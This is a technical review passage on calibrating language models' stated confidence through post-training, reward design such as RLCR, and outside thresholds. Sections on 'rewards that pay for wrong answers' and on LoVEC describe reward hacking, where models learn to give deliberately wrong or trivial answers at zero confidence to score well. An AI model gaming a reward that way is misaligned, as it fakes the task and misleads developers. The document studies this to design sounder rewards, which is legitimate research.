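| C is well below A, but D is close to B | Errors take over once the instruction is far away | Restate it |
| D is well below B | Errors outweigh even a fresh instruction | Correct the history or start a new conversation |

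With 300 questions in each arm, a difference of less than about 8 percentage points in a simple share, such as the share of replies that hedge, could be due to chance. The score subtracts one share from another, so it needs more questions for the same precision, though using the same questions in every arm helps. A fifth arm with correct but equally firm answers in the history is also worth adding. If the model does as badly there as in the arm with errors, it is copying the firm tone, and removing the errors from the history won't help.

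## Training a model to report its uncertainty

Training changes a model's weights, so a trained model could report its uncertainty without needing an instruction in every conversation. But ordinary post-training is one source of overconfidence, so a developer who wants calibrated answers may have to correct that first.

### What ordinary post-training does to calibration

GPT-4 is the best-known example of post-training hurting calibration. In 2023 OpenAI published plots showing that the model's answers to multiple-choice questions were clearly better calibrated before post-training than after. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite this as a general pattern that holds even when accuracy improves. They attribute part of it to the chat format, because chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

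More recent studies compare the stages of post-training, in which a model first gets supervised training on example answers and then preference training, often with direct preference optimization (DPO). *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral 7B, using confidence based on the meanings of sampled answers. The pretrained and supervised versions were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated.

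This happens because the training stages reward different things. Pretraining and supervised training score the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token. This is a proper scoring rule, so if 70% of similar texts continue with A and 30% with B, the model scores best by giving A a probability of 70%. Suppose instead that the model is rewarded for correct answers, and that A is right 70% of the time and B 30%. A model that samples them in those proportions is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, while one that always writes A is right 70% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, even though A is still right only 70% of the time.

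Moon measured this in four open model families by subtracting accuracy from the average probability of the chosen option on multiple-choice questions. From supervised to preference training, this overconfidence rose by 0.093 on average, while accuracy hardly changed (−0.005). Most of the damage was a uniform sharpening of the probabilities, which temperature scaling can reverse. With a fitted constant $T$, the method replaces each probability $p_i$ with

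$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 2$, a split of 90% to 10% becomes 75% to 25%. After Moon fitted $T$ for each stage, calibration error differed between the stages by at most 0.015 and AUROC by at most 0.016, so the models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones almost equally well at every stage. A developer with access to the token probabilities can correct this kind of overconfidence with little computation, but the correction doesn't change a percentage that the model writes in its reply.

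Before any such repair, the sharpening appears as confident mistakes. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, made 258 confident errors after supervised training and 621 after preference training. Across the model families in that study, preference training and reinforcement learning multiplied confident errors by up to 13.7.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has a similar effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. On competition problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its confidence varied less from answer to answer.

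Supervised training can repair the damage. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared three ways of further training a small Qwen3 model that had already been through reinforcement learning, using the same data for each. The copy with supervised training had a calibration error of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879, compared with an AUROC of 0.809 after more reinforcement learning. The training data covered the same seven benchmarks as the tests and included exercises in judging the model's own answers, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar subjects.

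The usefulness of a model's confidence also depends on when it is measured. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it reasoned, but that its confidence in finished answers was the most useful for filtering out bad ones. A single calibration figure for a reasoning model can hide such a difference.

### Supervised targets from the model's own record

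To teach a model to report its confidence accurately, a developer needs training examples with the right confidence figures. Figures based on human confidence would be wrong for the model, because people and models find different questions hard. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, used the model's own success rate as the figure instead.

Researchers had GPT-3 answer about a hundred kinds of arithmetic question, such as adding two three-digit numbers, with 100 questions of each kind. If it got 32 of the 100 right, they labeled all 100 answers "32%" and trained GPT-3 to write that figure after each answer as its confidence. The labels are crude, since even the answer to 10 × 10 gets a low figure if GPT-3 usually fails at two-digit multiplication.

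After GPT-3 was trained to state its confidence in its answers to addition and subtraction questions, the skill carried over to two new sets of questions, but not reliably. One set had several correct answers per question, as in "name a prime number below 208", and was much easier for the model, with a median accuracy of 65% compared with 21% in training. The model was underconfident on this set, but its Brier score of 0.22 (lower is better) was much better than those of token probabilities (0.37) and a constant confidence level chosen on the training questions (0.34). On the other set, multiplication and division, the model's score of 0.155 was no better than the constant's (0.153) and worse than that of token probabilities (0.104). The model also seemed to write only percentages that had appeared in its training examples. Fifty worked examples in the prompt did almost as well as the 10,000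 training examples.

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the idea with a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini. The table shows how reliable the model's stated confidence was on one set of hard academic questions after it was trained on different material. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

| Trained on | AUROC | ECE |
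|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| The same kind of academic questions | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| School mathematics | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Trivia | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Comparing confidence between questions, all three subjects | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Calibration error fell substantially even when the training questions came from another subject. Part of that drop was easy to achieve, because a model that had been about 90% sure of everything only had to lower its figures. Discrimination carried over less well and was still close to chance after training on trivia. In the last row, training the model to compare confidence improved its ranking of answers but didn't teach it to change its absolute figures, so it stayed as overconfident as before.

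### Why a squared penalty keeps the model accurate

Reinforcement learning doesn't require a target confidence for each answer. The developer has the model write an answer and a confidence, checks the answer, and gives a reward based on both the answer's correctness and the stated confidence. The hard part is designing a reward that a model can't get by answering badly.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used one point for a right answer minus the squared error of the confidence. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With $z = 1$ for a right answer, $z = 0$ for a wrong one and stated confidence $q$, the reward is:

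$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in $q$ gives a simpler form:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only at $q = p$, so the model does best by reporting the true probability. This leaves $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, if "Jefferson" has a 60% chance of being right and "Adams" has a 30% chance, reporting those probabilities earns an average of 0.36 for "Jefferson" and 0.09 for "Adams".

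Without the point for being right, the best expected reward would be $-p(1-p)$. Answering "Jefferson" at 60% confidence would then lose 0.24 on average, while an absurd answer at 0% confidence would lose nothing. A model trained on calibration alone can therefore get a perfect score by deliberately giving wrong answers and reporting 0% confidence in them.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, a model that had only been pretrained. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so uncertainty was often warranted. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward for correctness only, and trained a second model of the same size to estimate whether the first one's answers were right. The "new questions" columns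 show averages over six other question sets, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | New questions: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, second model rates | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
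| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained for correctness alone had a calibration error of 0.37, exactly the gap between its 63% accuracy and 100% confidence, so it must have stated nearly 100% every time. The same holds for the new questions. RLCR removed almost all of that gap on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by about one point. It also beat the second model, which takes twice the memory to run.

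Part of the gain comes from the prompt, because RLCR asks the model to analyze its uncertainty before giving a confidence figure. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write the same analysis lowered its calibration error slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's error was still only 0.09.

MIT EECS's announcement, *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, reports a reduction in calibration error of up to 90%, which matches the HotpotQA result. On the new questions, the error was 54% lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but at 0.21 it was still large. On questions outside HotpotQA, the model's confidence figures for contradictory answers also added up to more than 100% when the researchers sampled the same question several times.

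Training on mathematics was less successful. RLCR matched the second model's ECE of 0.10, but its AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the second model. A short supervised warm-up on 500 uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78. But the warm-up also lowered accuracy on unfamiliar questions from 50.9% to 43.8%, possibly because the model lost some of what it had learned in earlier training.

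### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Small changes to the formula can reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards have this effect and then trained models with them. If the squared penalty counts double, for example, the best expected reward for trying to answer correctly is $p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$. This is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%, so on those questions the model gets a higher reward by giving a wrong answer at 0% confidence, which scores zero.

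The table compares that threshold with the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B after training on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs removed.

| Reward | A wrong answer pays when $p$ is below | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and squared penalty | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double squared penalty | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
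| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared penalty only | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The drops in accuracy closely match the theory. Doubling the penalty reduced the model's accuracy by a sixth on easy questions but by more than half on hard ones, where its chance of being right was more often below 50%. At the end of training, some of its replies were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

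Models don't always learn to exploit the loophole. The double penalty barely reduced accuracy on one collection of mathematics problems, but reduced it to zero on another. A reward that passes the mathematical test can still give poor results, since the proof describes the best possible policy and training may never reach it. One such reward lowered accuracy on the easy part of the second collection from 53% to 33%.

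A developer can still choose, among the safe rewards, whether to penalize overconfidence or underconfidence more. The squared penalty is the same whether the stated confidence is ten points too high or ten points too low. The reward that did badly on mathematics penalizes overconfidence much more heavily, subtracting 3.6 points for a wrong answer given at 99% confidence, compared with 0.98 under RLCR. In most of the tests, models trained with rewards that were harsh on overconfidence ended up more cautious than those trained with lenient ones. This could suit an application where a confident error does more harm than needless doubt.

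### Whether calibration costs accuracy

According to RLCR's proof, the same solution is best for both accuracy and calibration. Ma and colleagues argue that the two goals still conflict during training. Suppose a model states 95% confidence on average but is right 60% of the time. If its more confident replies are also more often right, an update that makes right answers more probable also makes confident replies more probable, which moves its average confidence further from 60%. An update that lowers its confidence also makes right answers less probable.

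DCPO uses separate rewards for correctness and calibration. The correctness reward changes only the probabilities of the tokens in the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward changes only those of the tokens in the confidence figure. The target for that figure also draws on the share of right answers among several attempts at the same question, which is a steadier guide than a single right or wrong verdict.

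Across five sets of mathematics problems, DCPO lowered the calibration error of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128, with about the same accuracy as training for correctness alone. RLCR's accuracy was 4.3 points lower in this comparison, but it lost only about one point on HotpotQA in the original experiments. He and colleagues, whose method is described below, trained two Qwen3 models on a mix of mathematics and HotpotQA. RLCR lost 0.8 points of accuracy in the smaller model and gained 0.3 in the larger. Calibration and accuracy probably do conflict, but how much depends on the model and the questions.

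### Confidence stuck on a few values

A model's calibration error can fall without the model getting better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model had switched from one set of frequently reported confidence values to another. From an easier to a harder set of problems, its accuracy fell by 39.1% but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

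Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model already writes now and then, and these models rarely write a low figure. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of writing figure $i$, $u_i$ its expected reward and $J$ the average reward over all figures, the push on figure $i$ is:

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model writes "95%" in 99 of 100 replies and "40%" in the other one. The squared penalty averages 0.54 for "95%" and 0.24 for "40%", so "40%" is much better. But training pushes the model only weakly towards "40%" because the model rarely writes it. The push is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.30 ≈ 0.003. If the model wrote the two figures equally often, the push would be 0.076, about 25 times stronger.

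Damani and colleagues may have seen better discrimination because they started from a model without post-training, while Wang and colleagues started from one that already tended to report high confidence.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. It samples 50 replies to each question and sets each reply's target halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and the reply's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the share is 0.6, so each right reply gets a target of 0.8 and each wrong one gets 0.3. The targets average 0.6, which keeps them calibrated for the question as a whole, and they also train the model to separate good replies from bad ones.

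The model solved many questions either every time or never, so 61% of the raw targets were 0 or 1. The researchers therefore drew equal numbers of examples for each target value. For wrong replies, they trained the model only on the confidence figure, so that it wouldn't learn to imitate bad reasoning. On 16 sets of questions, starting with CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods, including RLCR and DCPO, while accuracy stayed similar.

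Supervised training can also leave a model stuck on one confidence figure. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to state confidence figures derived from its own P(True). In two of the three runs, the model wrote "29%" for about 99% of its answers. The Brier score improved because 29% was much closer to the model's real accuracy than its usual near-certainty, but the figure was useless for choosing between answers. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5 7B, which used 14 different values. Anyone training a model this way should count the distinct figures it writes before looking at ECE.

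### Training a model to follow a stated threshold

A developer can also train a model to choose between answering and abstaining without stating a numerical confidence. The simplest way is to use a fixed penalty for wrong answers during training, which teaches the model a single confidence threshold for answering. Applications with different stakes then need separate models, so it would be better to train one model to follow whatever threshold $t$ the prompt states.

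The obvious method is to put a random threshold $t$ in each training prompt and give a reward of 1 for a right answer, $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. An earlier project, Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT), did this, but the model behaved the same at every threshold. The researchers attributed this to the noise from training on so many thresholds at once.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a simpler cause in the arithmetic of the training algorithm. The algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of replies to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of their spread. The result says how strongly to encourage or discourage each reply. Here is the calculation for a group of eight replies, six right and two wrong:

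| | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for right, wrong | 1, −1 | 1, −9 |
| Average reward | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Right, wrong after subtracting the average | +0.5, −1.5 | +2.5, −7.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.87 | 4.33 |
| Right, wrong after dividing | +0.58, −1.73 | +0.58, −1.73 |

The penalty for a wrong answer is nine times as large at the higher threshold, but after the division the model gets the same training signal. The same happens in any group with only two kinds of outcome, and a group with only one kind gives no signal.

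Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions keep some information about the threshold. In a group with four right answers, two wrong answers and two abstentions, abstaining scores 0.25 below the group average at $t = 0.5$ and 1.75 above it at $t = 0.9$, so the model learns to abstain only at the higher threshold. But such groups were rare in training and became rarer as it continued.

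The new method, RLEC, leaves out the division, but the penalty for a wrong answer then grows without limit as $t$ approaches 1. At $t = 0.99$ a wrong answer would lose 99 points, and a few such questions could outweigh all the others. RLEC therefore multiplies all rewards by $(1-t)^b$, which shrinks them at high thresholds without changing which decision is best.

With $b = 0$, the penalties keep their full size, and the abstention rate fluctuated wildly during training. With $b = 1$, a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one loses $t$, so the gap between them is 1 at every threshold. Groups of right and wrong answers then carry no information about $t$, as in ERT, and the model again did not learn to distinguish the thresholds. RLEC raises $b$ gradually from 0 to 1 so that the model learns to distinguish them early and its behavior stabilizes later.

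The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions and tested it on eight sets of questions. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. ERT and a method with a fixed penalty hardly responded to the threshold. When the researchers put the division back into RLEC, it also stopped responding, which is good evidence for their explanation. The model lost little knowledge in training. When told to answer every question, it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

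An accuracy of 81% still falls short of a 90% target, and results varied widely between question sets. The model met every target on school mathematics. On SimpleQA, the set of obscure factual questions, it could answer only about 5% correctly and should have abstained nearly always, but it missed its targets by 38 percentage points on average. A model that was wrong every time it answered would have missed by 45. The model scored better on SimpleQA than it did after ordinary training, but worse than it would have by always abstaining, and the same was true of a 30-billion-parameter version. People who ask a chat model about little-known facts would benefit least from this training.

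RLEC and RLCR can do the same job, since software can compare RLCR's confidence figure with any threshold. Their trade-offs between errors and coverage were similar. In these tests, though, RLCR reported confidence only in multiples of 10%, so thresholds of 82% and 88% had the same effect. On competition mathematics, RLEC responded to thresholds one percentage point apart, even up to 95%, although the thresholds used in training went no higher than 90%.

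Supervised training is a less reliable way to teach a threshold. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B with examples of when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3, which it had not seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds correctly answered more often at the lower threshold, with 64% of questions answered at 0.3 and 27% at 0.5. Both versions failed to follow the threshold reliably when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words. At a threshold of 0.75, this request raised the share of questions the first version answered from 1% to over 93%. Abstention learned in training can therefore depend on the exact wording of the prompt, much as prompted abstention does, so the paraphrase and threshold checks described earlier apply to trained models too.

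### Confidence in longer answers

All these methods depend on there being one short answer that software can mark as right or wrong. A biography or a medical explanation contains many claims, some solid and some doubtful. *LoVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence of such texts.

During training, another model checks every sentence against supplied evidence and gives it a factuality score $f$. Both scores are divided by 10. The reward for a confidence of $c$ rises with:

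$$f\log c + (1-f)\log(1-c)$$

This is highest when $c = f$. It penalizes confident errors much more than a squared penalty would, which Zhang and colleagues consider right for risky subjects. They also tried preference training on pairs of texts with the same sentences. Each sentence carries the fact-checker's score in the preferred text and a random wrong score in the other. This version needs the fact-checker only once, to prepare the data.

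On three sets of questions with long answers, the trained models were better calibrated than methods that sample several answers and compare them. They were also about 20 times faster, because they generate the scores along with the text. The training also carried over to short questions.

The reward does not penalize false statements. A model can earn full marks by giving a false sentence a score of 0, or by writing only safe, obvious sentences and giving them a score of 10. Tan and colleagues' results show the extent to which a model may do this when it is rewarded only for calibration. Zhang and colleagues add separate rewards for informative content and correct format to prevent this. A developer who uses the method should therefore compare how many true, specific claims the model makes, and how well it scores them, before and after training. The scores can also be no better than the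 fact-checker, so claims that the evidence doesn't cover need a separate test.

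## Choosing between a prompt, an outside threshold and training

A deployer who wants a model to signal doubt can instruct it to in the prompt, train it to, or use an outside threshold. With an outside threshold, software replaces an answer with "I don't know" if the answer's confidence score is below $t$. Most papers test only one of these options, on their own models and questions, so their results are hard to compare. A few studies have tried two or more on the same model.

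### Prompted and trained ratings of the same answers

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) made an early, direct case against relying on prompts. The study had small open models answer questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, without seeing the answer options, and compared several ways of rating the same answers. Two methods used prompts, one asking for a written probability and the other reading P(True) from the token probabilities.

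For the trained rating, they used about 20,000 graded answers to other questions to teach each model to predict whether an answer was right. The training changed only a small add-on to the network, which they switched on for rating and off for answering, so the answers stayed the same.

Prompted ratings were poorly calibrated, and their calibration did not improve as the models became more accurate. Their discrimination improved slightly, but it was still far worse for the best model with a prompt than for the weakest model with training. Comparing ten sampled answers gave good calibration but very weak discrimination.

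The trained ratings had an average calibration error of 0.108 and an AUROC of 0.716. That AUROC is still modest, about the same as in the earlier simulation where abstaining lost half of the right answers.

The training needed fairly little data and compute. About 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as 20,000, and a full run took one to three days of GPU time. It also needed a penalty for changing the model's ordinary predictions, because calibration error was nearly three times as high without one.

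To check what the training had taught, Kapoor and colleagues also replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original grades, so only the questions could help predict the grade. The resulting ratings were surprisingly good but clearly worse than the normal ones. The trained models had therefore learned partly which questions are hard and partly which answers fit them. Mistral 7B was even better at rating Llama 2 7B's answers than Llama 2 7B was. A deployer who can't train a closed commercial model could therefore train a small open model to rate its answers.

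The ratings held up on subjects that were almost absent from the training data. Programming was a harder test, because the training data contained none. Kapoor and colleagues used 62 easy programming problems:

| Model | Programs that worked | ECE, prompted | ECE, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.2% | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
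| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

Discrimination improved in all three models, but calibration improved in only one. Llama 2's AUROC means little because the model got only two programs right. The two Mistral results suggest that a trained rating can rank answers on a new task even when its confidence level is far off.

In a small user study, people took an exam while seeing Mistral's answers, each with a confidence score. They followed the answers more often when a calibrated score was high, and mostly ignored randomly generated scores. The scores helped the weakest participants most and did little for average accuracy. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which ordinary users don't.

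### Training a model to hedge without labels

Eikema and colleagues trained models to express doubt in words without using graded answers. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), samples ten answers to each question. For each answer, it calculates the share of the other nine that don't contradict it and adds a phrase expressing a matching level of confidence.

Suppose six of the ten answers name Jefferson and four name Adams. Each Jefferson answer agrees with five of the other nine, or 56%, so it is reworded with "It is likely that...". Each Adams answer agrees with three of the other nine, or 33%, so it is reworded with "somewhat doubtful". The model then trains on all ten answers, so it should still name Jefferson about six times in ten, and only the wording should change.

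The table gives faithfulness scores (cMFG) on PopQA. The trained models received only the ordinary prompt for a short answer, with no request to hedge.

| | Tulu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Prompt asking for uncertainty | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| FUT, hedge at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| FUT, hedge within the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

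Training helped much more than the prompt did, and it also helped on two other sets of questions, where OLMo 2 13B scored 0.76 and 0.77. Its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points. Preparing the data took 15 hours, and training each model took about two and a half hours on one GPU.

This comparison used a fairly simple prompt. *MetaFaith*'s best prompts reached 0.63 to 0.69 on a different set of models, so the gap between training and the best available prompt is probably smaller than in the table. Only the two OLMo models with the hedge inside the sentence scored above 0.75, the score a model gets by hedging everything at 50%.

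Because FUT uses no grades, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time learns to call that answer "certain". FUT can also produce replies that are faithful but not very useful, such as naming someone as a film's director and adding that the answer is probably wrong. A deployer might prefer to have software replace such replies with "I don't know".

### A small trained model beside large prompted ones

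In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that their ERT model ignored the threshold in its prompt. They also tried leaving the threshold out of the prompt. In that version, the model states a confidence $q$, and software abstains for it whenever $q$ is below the threshold $t$.

They derived the reward by averaging over all thresholds. At a threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns $2t-1$, so answering pays when the probability of being right is above $t$. A model that states $q$ answers at every threshold below $q$ and abstains at every threshold above it. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, its average reward is:

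$$\int_0^q (2z-1)\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2zq - q^2 = z - (q-z)^2$$

RLCR uses this reward, so training a model to state calibrated confidence is the same as training it for every threshold at once.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way on mathematics. On 100 very hard problems (BeyondAIME) and SimpleQA's questions about obscure facts, they compared it with much larger models that they only prompted for a confidence figure. The last column gives the best Brier score a model with the same accuracy could get by always stating the same confidence.

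| Questions | Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3-4B, prompted | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| | Qwen3-4B, trained for correctness | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| | Qwen3-4B, trained for confidence too | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| | GPT-5, prompted | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 54.4% | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
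| Obscure facts | Qwen3-4B, prompted | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| | Qwen3-4B, trained for confidence too | 5.8% | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| | GPT-5, prompted | 43.8% | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking), prompted | 30.8% | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 54.5% | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

On mathematics, the small trained model separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than any of the large prompted models. GPT-5 solved far more problems, but its stated confidence was barely more informative than assigning the same confidence to every answer. Comparing the Qwen3 rows gives stronger evidence for training because they share a base model. The comparison also shows that training for correctness alone produced some of the improvement in AUROC.

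On obscure facts, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed ahead of the trained model. Wu and colleagues describe the trained model's calibration as on par with that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini was very badly calibrated. The trained model was right on about 6% of the questions and had a calibration error of 0.46, so its average stated confidence was probably around 50%. As in Kapoor and colleagues' programming test, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones carried over to the new subject much better than the level of confidence did.

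The researchers also trained versions that rate each step of a solution, using grades only for the final answer. One version multiplied the step ratings to rate the whole solution. If every step in a wrong ten-step solution is rated at 80%, the product is about 11%, which looks suitably low for the whole solution, but the ratings of the faulty steps are still too high. Another version used only the lowest step rating, so the model had to rate at least one step low to give a wrong solution a low rating. This version was better at finding wrong steps, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.74 for the product and 0.62 before training.

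### Letting software apply the threshold

Software only compares two numbers, so it can't misapply a threshold the way the prompted models did. Moon tested software thresholds on the same 12 small checkpoints that had barely responded to thresholds in the prompt.

The model answers the question under an instruction never to abstain. In a fresh chat, the software asks the model whether that answer is right and records P(True), the probability the model assigns to the answer being right. The software then recalibrates P(True) using questions with known answers. For example, if only 60% of answers with a P(True) of around 0.95 were right, it converts 0.95 to 0.6. It passes the answer on only if the recalibrated probability is above the threshold $t$.

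Moon compared this with the prompt that states the threshold and adds the "I abstain" line. A right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns $t$. The gains in the table are average points per question above the score for always abstaining. "Perfect" means answering exactly the questions the model gets right.

| $t$ | Answered, prompt | Answered, software | Accuracy, software | Gain, prompt | Gain, software | Gain, perfect |
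|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 71% | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 82% | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 89% | −0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

Coverage fell as $t$ rose with the outside threshold, but not with the prompt. The threshold's advantage in points was clear at $t = 0.5$, too small to be certain at 0.75 and tiny at 0.9. The large gap between the outside threshold and perfect selection comes from the confidence signal. Software can apply any threshold exactly, but it can't separate right and wrong answers that have the same P(True).

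These results also come from favourable conditions, because Moon recalibrated P(True) on questions from the same sets as the test questions. When it was recalibrated on trivia questions and tested on the harder PopQA questions, the software answered 29% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than both the prompt and always abstaining. With the two sets swapped, it was too cautious, which hurt its score much less. A deployer should therefore recalibrate on questions at least as hard as the ones users will ask.

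Customers of a closed model often can't read P(True), but they can ask for a confidence figure in the reply. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested outside thresholds on such figures with 11 open models of up to 14 billion parameters. Two hundred labelled questions per task served to recalibrate the stated figure $c$:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{c}{1-c} + b\right)$$

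Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. This is called Platt scaling. Temperature scaling is the same formula with $b = 0$ and $a = 1/T$. It can't move a confidence from above 50% to below 50%, so it can't fix the calibration of a model that always states high confidence and is usually wrong. Gemma 3 1B was such a model on school science questions, with an accuracy of 25.5%. Temperature scaling lowered its calibration error from 0.69 to 0.26, and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.03.

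But Gemma's AUROC was 0.52 both before and after recalibration. When $a$ is positive, Platt scaling keeps all answers in the same order, so at any given coverage the software passes on the same answers as before. The recalibrated figures correctly show that the model is right about a quarter of the time, but they barely help a deployer choose which answers to trust.

Shen then looked for thresholds that would keep errors among answered questions below 20% with 95% confidence. Only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and task had such a threshold, and none had one for a 10% limit, partly because the samples were small. For a single threshold chosen in advance, it takes 29 answers without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 10%, because $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05. Trying many thresholds requires more answers.

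The best result was for Qwen2.5 14B on science, where the software let through 99.8% of the answers and 8.1% of those were wrong. The model got 8.2% of all the questions wrong, so the threshold made almost no difference. On TruthfulQA, the threshold had a larger effect for the same model, lowering the error rate from 21.5% overall to 14.2% on the 43.6% of questions that the software answered.

Thresholds didn't carry over between tasks here either. When Shen applied thresholds chosen on the science questions to TruthfulQA, all five tested models exceeded the 20% error limit by 1 to 31 points.

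### All three options on one model

Moon also used OLMo 3 7B to compare a prompt, an outside threshold and training. The trained model was the version described earlier that had learned two thresholds, 0.5 and 0.9. Its training examples came from 2,276 trivia questions and its own recalibrated P(True).

At a threshold of 0.75, which its training did not include, the trained model did no better than the best prompt or always abstaining. It withheld about 94% of the correct answers whose recalibrated P(True) was above 75%.

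The outside threshold needed no training and did better. Under the penalties for wrong answers described earlier, where always abstaining scores zero, it scored 0.112 points per question at a threshold of 0.5, 0.036 at 0.75 and slightly below zero at 0.9. It needed few labelled questions. At 0.75, the score was −0.042 with 100 of them, 0.023 with 200 and 0.036 with all 2,540 Moon had. Without recalibration, the score would have been −0.887.

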